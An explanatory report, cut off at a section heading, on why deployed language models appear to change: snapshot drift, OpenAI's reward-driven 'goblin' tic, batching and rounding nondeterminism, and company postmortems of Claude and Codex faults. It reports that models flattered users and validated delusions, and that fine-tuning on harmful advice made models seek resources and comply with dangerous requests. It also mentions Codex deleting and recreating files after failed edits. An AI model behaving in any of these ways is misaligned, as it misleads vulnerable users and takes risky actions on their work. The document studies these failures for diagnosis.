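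GPT-4 also answered far fewer opinion-survey questions in June than in March, down from 97.6 percent to 22.1 percent. In June it often replied that an AI has no personal opinions. A researcher using it to simulate survey respondents would have seen a serious failure, though OpenAI may well have intended the change.

On questions from the American medical licensing exam, accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of the answers differed. At most 8.2 percent of the questions can therefore have gone from right to wrong, and at most 4 percent from wrong to right. Running the same version twice shows how much of this kind of disagreement is noise. When the older GPT-3.5 was run twice on the opinion survey, 2.8 percent of the answers differed between runs of the March snapshot and 7.0 percent between runs of the June snapshot. Between the two snapshots, 27 percent of the answers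 changed.

Chen and colleagues attributed the decline to GPT-4 having become worse at following instructions. When they asked for a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, it complied 99.5 percent of the time in March and 0.5 percent in June, because it had started to capitalise the first letter. This explanation describes what many of the failures had in common, but not what OpenAI changed in training or why the change had this effect. A general decline would also not explain why GPT-3.5's score on the prime-number test rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent over the same months.

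### The goblins

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models often mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI did find the cause of this stranger change, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) describes how.

The first clue came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this alarming and did not yet know the cause.

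After the release of GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase in these words, and a second investigation looked at where the words occurred. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. If the increase had merely reflected an internet trend, it would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

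The personality's system prompt was an obvious possible cause, since it asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so the investigators also examined training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that earn high rewards. The team used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked.

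That explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not in the others, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The team tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without that prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, so a habit that training strengthens with the prompt can also appear without it.

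A feedback loop probably made the overuse of "goblin" worse. Engineers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. If the rewarded answers mention goblins more often, so do the examples, and the next round of training makes the word more likely again. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

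OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

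The explanation is convincing because several kinds of evidence agree. The words clustered around one personality, the reward for that personality favoured them, and they spread during training as the theory predicts. OpenAI's account doesn't include the most direct test, which would be to repeat the training without the reward and see whether the goblins disappear. It also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness came to favour goblins, and OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

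Controlled experiments confirm that training can change behaviour it was not meant to change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more inclined to seek resources for themselves and to comply with dangerous requests, although the training data covered neither. Correct medical advice had a far smaller effect, so fine-tuning itself was not responsible. In a preliminary run, the average across seven kinds of behaviour did not change at all, because the shift was concentrated in a few of them.

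One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. With reasoning off, its answers changed steadily as the share of harmful advice in its training grew, but with reasoning on, they looked normal until that share reached 90 percent. A regression can therefore go unnoticed until a user or a company changes a setting.

### A reversal under one name

OpenAI's staff could inspect rewards and training data, but outsiders usually see only the model's answers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who seem to be losing touch with reality. In each 20-turn conversation, another model, Kimi K2, played a user who brought up conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania. Graders marked every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing and suggesting outside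 help.

The team tested ChatGPT-5 in early October 2025 under the developer name gpt-5-chat-latest. An earlier project had run its own test under the same name in mid-August, and the team compared the results for the 14 opening messages that both tests used. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, but by October helpful behaviours were ahead by a similar margin.

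Those ratios are based on grading by GPT-5. Human graders also found more helpful than harmful behaviour in October, but only by about 2.6 to 1, so the size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The older ChatGPT-4o had about the same results in both months, so differences in how the two projects ran their tests are unlikely to have caused the change.

Kirgis and colleagues do not identify a cause, but according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 to respond better to people in distress. On a deliberately difficult set of mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3 percent for the August version to 92.6 percent for the updated one. OpenAI's documentation says that gpt-5-chat-latest points to the snapshot ChatGPT is using at the time, so this update is the likely explanation,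 but nobody has confirmed it by testing the two snapshots on the same 14 conversations. OpenAI did not publish the addendum until October 27, so before then an outside researcher could have seen the reversal without knowing about the update.

The same update may have made the model slightly worse at answering factual questions. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, fell from 46 to 44 percent. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the fall is just within what chance could produce. It could also be a real side effect of training for another purpose, but we can't tell from these figures alone.

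Google's models have also changed during research projects. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. The Gemini versions available to the researchers changed twice while they were designing the test, and they tested the March, May and June 2025 releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the categories of physical violence and the sexual assault of minors, the June release made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. The researchers suggest that their work contributed to the improvement. OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for GPT-5.3 Instant that scores for earlier models may differ slightly from those it previously published, because it keeps updating those models.

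Even on the same day, a model may behave differently under the same name. Kirgis and colleagues also compared ChatGPT-4o in the chat window with the version that OpenAI offers developers for studying it. The developer version showed 1.7 times as much harmful behaviour, while the chat window version referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. Extra fine-tuning, a different system prompt, safety filters or less precise copies of the weights could each produce such a gap, and outsiders cannot tell which did.

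## Why can the same model answer the same prompt differently?

A model can answer differently from one request to the next even if the weights, the system prompt and the user's text stay the same. Most of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly at random. The rest comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can depend on how many other people are using the service.

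### Deliberate randomness

Engineers call the raw score that a model gives each possible next token a logit. If zⱼ is the logit of token j and T is the temperature, the probability of that token, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains, is:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σ exp(zₖ/T)

The sum covers all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Take the unfinished sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), and suppose that only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next. At a temperature of 1, the numbers might look like this:

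| Next token | Logit | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| eggs | 10.0 | 60% | 0 to 0.60 |
| butter | 9.3 | 30% | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| milk | 8.2 | 10% | 0.90 to 1 |

The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. A draw of 0.42 gives "eggs" and a draw of 0.71 gives "butter". Two runs would pick the same token here 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

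Models are usually more certain than this, but two runs have many chances to diverge over a long answer. If a model gave one token a 99 percent probability and a single alternative 1 percent at each of 300 steps, two runs would produce identical text only about once in 400 tries.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Answers vary even at a temperature of zero, where there is no random draw. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT wrote different programs for the same request at this setting, and noted that experts disagreed about the reason. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published the clearest explanation, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in September 2025.

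The differences start with how computers add. They keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that kept three digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round that to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab took four numbers and their negatives, which should add up to zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

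Generating one token takes billions of additions, which a graphics chip divides among many cores. The operations that a language model uses to generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order if the chip receives the same work. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same multiplication of two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, the result was identical every time. This is evidence against a popular theory that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order each time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gave this explanation.

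A busy server groups requests from different users into a batch because processing them together is much more efficient. The size of the batch changes as requests arrive and finish, so the chip may not do the same work each time it receives the same prompt. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum among them. For example, one core might add 100 numbers in sequence, or five cores might add 20 each and then combine their subtotals. The two methods can round differently even though the numbers are the same.

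In this way, other users' requests can affect an answer without any of their text entering it. Besides batch size, the arithmetic can also change when a server processes a long prompt in several pieces or reuses stored results from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that both can alter the logits.

### How a rounding error changes a word

These errors are tiny and usually don't change which token has the highest logit, but they can when two tokens' logits are almost equal. Many models run in bf16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. Between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, bf16 numbers are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart, according to *FoAViS* (2026), a study of a computer-vision system. Between 8 and 16, e is 3, so the spacing is 0.0625, and bf16 can represent 10 and 10.0625 but nothing in between.

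Suppose that "eggs" has an exact logit of 10.032 and "butter" 10.010. In bf16, "eggs" rounds up to 10.0625 and "butter" rounds down to 10, so the software picks "eggs". If a different order of addition lowers the logit for "eggs" by 0.001, to 10.031, it also rounds down to 10. The tokens are now tied, and the software has to break the tie with a fixed rule, such as picking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which could be "butter".

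Yuan and colleagues report a case where two answers to the same question split at a choice between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. The first lead corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is exactly one bf16 step for numbers between 16 and 32, so a single rounding step may have been enough to erase that lead. Each run then continued from a different text, and the answers could differ more with every token.

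Near-ties explain many of these splits, but not all. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small model in bf16 and in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. Changing the number format alters the rounding, as changing the batch size does. Of 100 answers to mathematics problems, 59 differed between the formats. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in bf16 at the point where the texts split. Another 22 answers matched when the final logits were recomputed with 32-bit numbers only where the top two were nearly tied. The researchers attribute the splits without a near-tie to errors that had built up earlier in the computation. Digits were eight times over-represented among the tokens that changed, so rounding can alter the numbers in an answer as well as its wording.

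### Eighty answers to one question

To measure this effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

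The effect can be larger in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 server set-ups, combining two types of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. The most sensitive was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Its accuracy in bf16 on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both kinds of variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

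The nine-point figure comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If a coin toss decided whether each answer was right, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, so the observed spread is about as wide as independent luck on each problem could make it. On a test of 500 problems, over 90 percent of the model's bf16 answers diverged somewhere in the text, but its accuracy varied by only about one point.

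Most people use chatbots at a temperature well above zero, where rounding also shifts the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant shifts except when a token's probability was close to 0 or 1. But the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens usually causes far more variation than rounding does. In the "know" and "have" example, rounding moved about 3 percentage points of probability from one token to others, so two runs using the same random draw would choose different tokens about 3 percent of the time. Two separate draws from the first run's probabilities would give different tokens about 56 percent of the time.

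### What it costs to get the same answer every time

Software is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. Such software is slower because it can't use some of the shortcuts that keep every core busy. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

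vLLM now includes a batch-invariant mode. SGLang, a similar program, gained a deterministic mode in September 2025, which its developers describe in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). These modes do not yet work perfectly for every model. When Qin and colleagues varied the batches for Google's Gemma 3 4B, vLLM's standard mode gave different logits in 226 of 296 comparisons. The batch-invariant mode still gave different ones in 103 or 54, depending on which software handled one part of the computation. Many such differences are too small to change a word. The team's own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 of its comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the standard modes.

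Few services offer repeatable answers to the public, probably because doing so slows their servers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could force the whole batch onto slower software and cut the server's output by 56 percent. To reduce the slowdown, *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding each batch to a repeatable size so that the server can keep using most of its faster software.

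Commercial services make weaker promises about repeatability. OpenAI has let developers set a sampling seed, which fixes the random draws. This seed is separate from the one used in training. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the resulting output as "(mostly) deterministic". Each answer also comes with a code called the system fingerprint, which changes when OpenAI adjusts the numerical set-up of its servers. This may happen a few times a year. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers can differ even when the seed and fingerprint match. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reported that the company had marked the seed setting for retirement in one interface and left it out of a newer one.

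Google's models have a similar seed setting, which LangChain, which makes developer software, describes as a best effort with no guarantee. GPT-5, like recent Claude models, does not let users set the temperature to zero, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes.

### A different answer or a worse one?

Batching can turn a right answer into a wrong one or, just as easily, the reverse. Rounding errors are unrelated to which token leads to the correct answer, so the gains and losses should roughly cancel out over many questions.

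Du and colleagues gave 100 mathematics problems to a 3-billion-parameter model in two number formats, bf16 and fp16. The model solved nine problems only in bf16 and ten only in fp16, so the result changed on 19 problems, although the total score was 27 percent in bf16 and 28 percent in fp16. Another model, which solved 66 percent of the problems, switched between right and wrong on only 2 percent of them.

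Yuan and colleagues compared six server set-ups with random sampling switched on. The DeepSeek model's average AIME'24 score in bf16 varied between set-ups by 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem, but by only 0.4 points with 64. The spread shrank for all four models, to less than a point in each case. Averaging over more answers would not remove the difference if some set-ups really made a model worse, so any lasting difference must be small.

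Kadadekar tested batching directly in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026). In models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature zero, changing the batch conditions changed how 0.14 percent of answers on ordinary ability tests were marked. Kadadekar then reran 55 cases, mostly safety questions, whose marks had changed before. In vLLM's standard mode, 22 changed again, but none did in its batch-invariant mode, which is good evidence that batching caused the changes.

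A separate experiment tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the answer, and found no overall effect. The test was weak because it could detect only differences of 4.7 points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1 percent of cases. Of the 31 answers that became more or less safe, 28 became less safe, but in a larger comparison of 15 models, changes towards refusing a request outnumbered changes towards complying by 159 to 81. A particular model could therefore shift slightly in one direction, but these results do not show a general decline.

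Mixture-of-experts models could be an exception. In these models, each token passes through only a few parts of the network, called experts. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can take from each batch, and Qin and colleagues point out that other people's tokens can then affect the computation itself. This effect goes beyond rounding, and there is no general reason to expect its gains and losses to cancel out.

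To show that quality had fallen, someone would need to run the same tasks many times under both conditions and find that significantly more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The mathematics test's split of nine to ten is no evidence of a fall, but a split of 15 to four would be, because chance alone would produce one at least that uneven only about 2 percent of the time. The gap should also persist with more runs.

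If a performance difference remained when the model ran in a batch-invariant mode, batching could not be the main cause. Engineers would then have reason to look for a change in the weights or a fault in the serving software, such as the compiler and routing faults that Anthropic found in 2025. Claims that a model gets worse at busy hours need the same kind of evidence, because heavier traffic can change individual answers even when average quality stays the same.

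## What did companies find when users said a model had got worse?

Other people's traffic can change a single answer without making a service worse on average, but sometimes the service has got worse. Anthropic published investigations of user complaints in September 2025 and April 2026, and OpenAI published one in October 2025. In each, the company traced most of the trouble to the serving stack or the harness, not to a new version of the model. The companies were reporting on their own products, and outsiders can check only parts of their accounts.

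### Requests sent to the wrong servers

In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers from Claude. At first, Anthropic's engineers couldn't tell these reports from normal variation in feedback, and they opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that they found a routing fault, a fault that corrupted some output, and a compiler fault.

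The routing fault began on August 5. Anthropic was preparing to let Claude Sonnet 4 handle prompts of up to a million tokens and had set up separate servers for them. Some ordinary short requests went to those servers by mistake, at first about 0.8 percent of all Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-prompt servers. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31.

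About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests misrouted was much smaller, which is possible because each person sends many. If each request independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 44 would have a 30 percent chance (1 − 0.992⁴⁴) of having at least one misrouted. At the 16 percent rate, someone who sent only two would have a 29 percent chance.

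Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a message, the same server would probably answer the follow-ups too, so bad answers came in runs. One programmer could get repeated bad answers from Claude while a colleague noticed nothing. The misrouting rate also depended on where a customer bought access. It peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's, so a developer who tried to confirm the complaints on Google's service would almost certainly have failed.

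Anthropic did not explain why the long-prompt servers gave worse answers. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, a comment thread from the same month, Kellogg guessed that the servers ran a differently trained model. If that is right, some users got different weights under the same model name, but Anthropic has not said so.

### Corrupted output and a missing token

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the Claude servers that run on TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. It occasionally caused the models to give a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic undid the change. The company did not publish the share of requests affected.

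The compiler fault started at almost the same time and was much harder to find. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. The fault was part of the reason the software sometimes threw away the token that the model had given the highest probability.

Before it picks a token, Claude's software discards the unlikely ones so that a random draw can't produce nonsense. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps them in order, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99 or 99.9 percent. Claude is too large for a single chip, so the probabilities are spread across many chips, and ranking them all takes time. Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens quickly. It can make mistakes among the least likely tokens, but those mistakes should do little harm.

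In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Claude computes probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler could convert some steps to a more precise 32-bit format because the chip handles it faster. Two parts of the program could then get different results for which token was the most likely. As a simplified example, suppose that "eggs" is the most likely token, with a probability of 60 percent. The nearest bf16 value is about 60.16 percent. If one part of the program records 60.16 as the highest probability, and another part compares the more precise value, 60.00, against it, "eggs" falls short and is dropped.

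The engineers put in a workaround. On August 26, 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the disagreement itself and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in approximate top-k. For certain batch sizes and model set-ups, the shortcut returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

Losing the most likely token is worse than the rounding differences that batching normally causes, which help about as often as they hurt. If "eggs", "butter" and "milk" have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent and "eggs" disappears, the software picks "butter" 75 percent of the time and "milk" the rest, and either is fine in a recipe. But if the missing token is a closing bracket with a probability of 99.9 percent, any replacement will probably break the program.

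The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had their debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. Complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, and the company undid the change for that model on September 12. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but removed the code anyway, and it replaced the shortcut with an exact method.

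Anthropic's usual checks had missed all of this. The company runs benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tries changes on a small group of users first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A small drop would also have been hard to detect. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a fault in 0.8 percent of requests could lower a score by no more than 0.8 points, while the standard error on a 1,000-question test is about 1.5 points for a model that gets 60 percent right. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

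### OpenAI's search for one large fault

Public complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, increased around the launch of the gpt-5-codex model on September 15, 2025, but neither the team's own use of the tool nor its main product statistics showed a problem. The company still assigned a group of engineers to work full time on proposing and testing possible causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several smaller faults, but no single large one that could explain a steady decline.

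To narrow the search, OpenAI moved all its employees to the set-up that customers used. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a piece of software on for some users and off for others. A new feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the machine that produced it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

OpenAI found that some of the older hardware gave slightly worse results. It ran its evaluations on each type of machine, and separately built a statistical model to predict whether people kept using Codex from one hour to the next, based on factors including the hardware, the software version and the time of day. Both methods pointed to the older machines, though the evidence from the statistical model was weaker. OpenAI withdrew those machines but did not say how much worse their results were.

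Long sessions were another cause. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When a session has nearly filled it, Codex has the model summarise the conversation, then replaces the conversation with the summary. OpenAI calls this compaction. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Each later summary is based partly on the previous one, so a detail left out of one summary is missing from those that follow. Because a growing share of sessions used compaction, the average user's experience could get worse without any change to the model.

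The investigators also found a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may pick when its output has to follow a set format. In the example they published, Codex explains part of a program in English and switches to Korean for the last sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions, so it would hardly show up in an average score. Users could still report it, because such odd output is much easier to recognise as a fault than slightly worse code.

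Some complaints were about the model's behavior. When an edit to a file failed, Codex occasionally deleted the file and tried to recreate it, which was risky if it was interrupted halfway. Users also said that tasks took longer, although the service's response times had improved overall. In a few of the reported sessions, the model retried a task, allowing more time on each attempt.

OpenAI published the possible causes it had ruled out, which companies seldom do. The team reviewed more than 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model and compared the exact tokens sent by versions from different months. The only difference was two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools, which the team concluded did not affect performance. Evaluations also ruled out the web-search option and two months of changes to the prompt.

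### A fault that the search missed

*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer John Fitch (writing as johnzfitch), reported a different problem in January 2026. It traced a severe slowdown to a change that OpenAI had released on October 1, 2025, a month before the company published its findings. When Codex runs a program on a user's computer, the program should inherit that computer's settings, including those that tell it where to find shared code for fast calculation. Codex had started to delete some of these settings without warning. Programs that depended on them still ran, but they used slow substitutes or ran on the ordinary processor instead of the graphics chip. In Fitch's test, restoring the settings cut the time for a calculation from 2.71 seconds to 0.239 seconds, making it 11.3 times as fast.

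OpenAI's records support this account. In its notes for Codex version 0.80.0, OpenAI acknowledged slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanked Fitch for the investigation. According to the explanation attached to OpenAI's fix, engineers had introduced the deletion as a sensible security precaution, not in response to a known threat. The code that the fix removed ran only in public releases, not in the builds engineers use for debugging, which made the fault less visible to the people most likely to look for it. OpenAI accepted the fix on January 9, the day after Fitch's report and 100 days after the first affected release.

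The October investigation had tested every version of Codex from 0.40 onward, including 0.43.0, where the deletion began. It still found no loss of performance, probably because the test machines did not depend on the deleted settings.

This fault slowed users' own programs but didn't affect the model's reasoning. It affected only certain kinds of computer set-up, and complaints had begun two weeks before it shipped, so it was not the large fault that OpenAI had been looking for. Fitch lists timeouts among its effects, so it may have caused some of the long retries that OpenAI saw, but nobody has shown that. For the people it affected, "Codex has got slower" was correct, and a week of full-time work by OpenAI's engineers had not explained the slowdown.

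### Three changes to Claude Code

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 were louder. Heavy users said it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in long tasks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps where the model reads a file, edits one or runs a program. She found that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before an edit to editing more or less straight away.

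Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. The first, on March 4, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to have frozen, and in internal tests medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the tool, but users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to find. Most people still left it on medium, and on April 7 the company raised the default again.

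The bug that made Claude forgetful came from a change meant to reduce processing. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that its reasons for each edit remain available. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of recent prompts, called a cache, to avoid processing the whole conversation again at each turn. The cache expires after an hour without activity, which makes the next message slow and expensive. On March 26, engineers shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

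Claude could keep working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. Each deletion also changed the prompt, so the servers could no longer use the cached copy. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. It fixed the problem on April 10.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which was rare in testing but ordinary for some customers. The programmer Simon Willison counted 11 idle sessions open the day after Anthropic published its findings, and estimated that he spent more of his prompting time in old sessions than in new ones. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company. One changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. When Anthropic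 later ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

On April 16, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt because the new model tended to write too much. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

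A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means three percentage points on a test where the model scores about 60 percent, each version would need about 2,050 tries before a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Anthropic published no error bars, and with a wide set of evaluations, a drop that large could also appear in one of them by chance, though the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

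| Product | Fault | When it was active | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Short requests on long-prompt servers | From August 5, 2025; routing fix September 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour |
| Claude | Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Three models; share unpublished |
| Claude | Most likely token dropped | Late August to September 12, 2025 | Confirmed on Haiku 3.5, probable on Opus 3 |
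| Codex | Older hardware | Dates unpublished | "Slight" |
| Codex | Repeated summaries | Grew as more sessions used them | Worse with each summary |
| Codex | Sampling bug | Dates unpublished | Under 0.25% of sessions |
| Codex | Deleted settings (Fitch) | October 1, 2025, to January 2026 | Over 10 times slower for some programs |
| Claude Code | Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Most users kept the default |
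| Claude Code | Lost reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Sessions idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code | Length instruction | April 16 to 20, 2026 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

### Why overlapping faults look random

A programmer who used Claude Code throughout that spring, switched back to high effort on March 5 and closed every session when a task was done would, from then on, have been unaffected by the three changes until April 16. Another who kept the default and returned to the same sessions each morning would have found Claude less thorough from March 4 and forgetful from March 26. On April 7 Claude would have become more thorough again but stayed forgetful. It would have been back to normal by April 11, then got worse again on April 16.

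If the two had compared notes on April 1, one would have called the tool fine and the other broken, and both would have been right. Neither could have worked out the cause from the other's experience. Thousands of such reports on a forum look like noise or baseless complaints. Anthropic described the combined effect as broad, inconsistent degradation, and had seen the same thing in 2025, when three faults affected different models on different chips.

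Users can also pick up habits from faults like these. Between March 26 and April 10, a user whose Claude Code session had become forgetful could fix the problem by starting a new one. That fault was gone after April 10, but a user who had learned to restart would not have known. Starting a new session might still help for another reason, since OpenAI found that long, repeatedly summarised sessions do worse, and it advises Codex users to keep conversations short.

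### How much the complaints proved

In all three cases, users noticed something wrong before the company's tests detected it, and the companies found real faults. Anthropic says users made its 2026 fixes possible by sending in feedback or posting examples that engineers could reproduce. A week before Anthropic published its findings, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned a popular alternative theory, that people had got used to the technology and begun to notice its flaws. That may well be true of some users, but it can't explain a bug that deleted the model's reasoning.

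Still, a real fault does not make every complaint about it correct. Suppose that Sonnet 4 gave a poor answer to 10 percent of requests when everything worked, and to every request that went to the wrong server. While 0.8 percent of requests were going to the wrong server, the routing fault would have caused only about 7 percent of poor answers. Somebody who got a bad answer in mid-August and blamed a fault would probably have been wrong about that answer. In the worst hour, on the same assumptions, the fault would have caused about two-thirds of poor answers.

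Three published cases in which a company found a cause are also weak evidence of how often complaints in general have one, because companies have little reason to publish a search that found nothing.

### Did the companies do it to save money?

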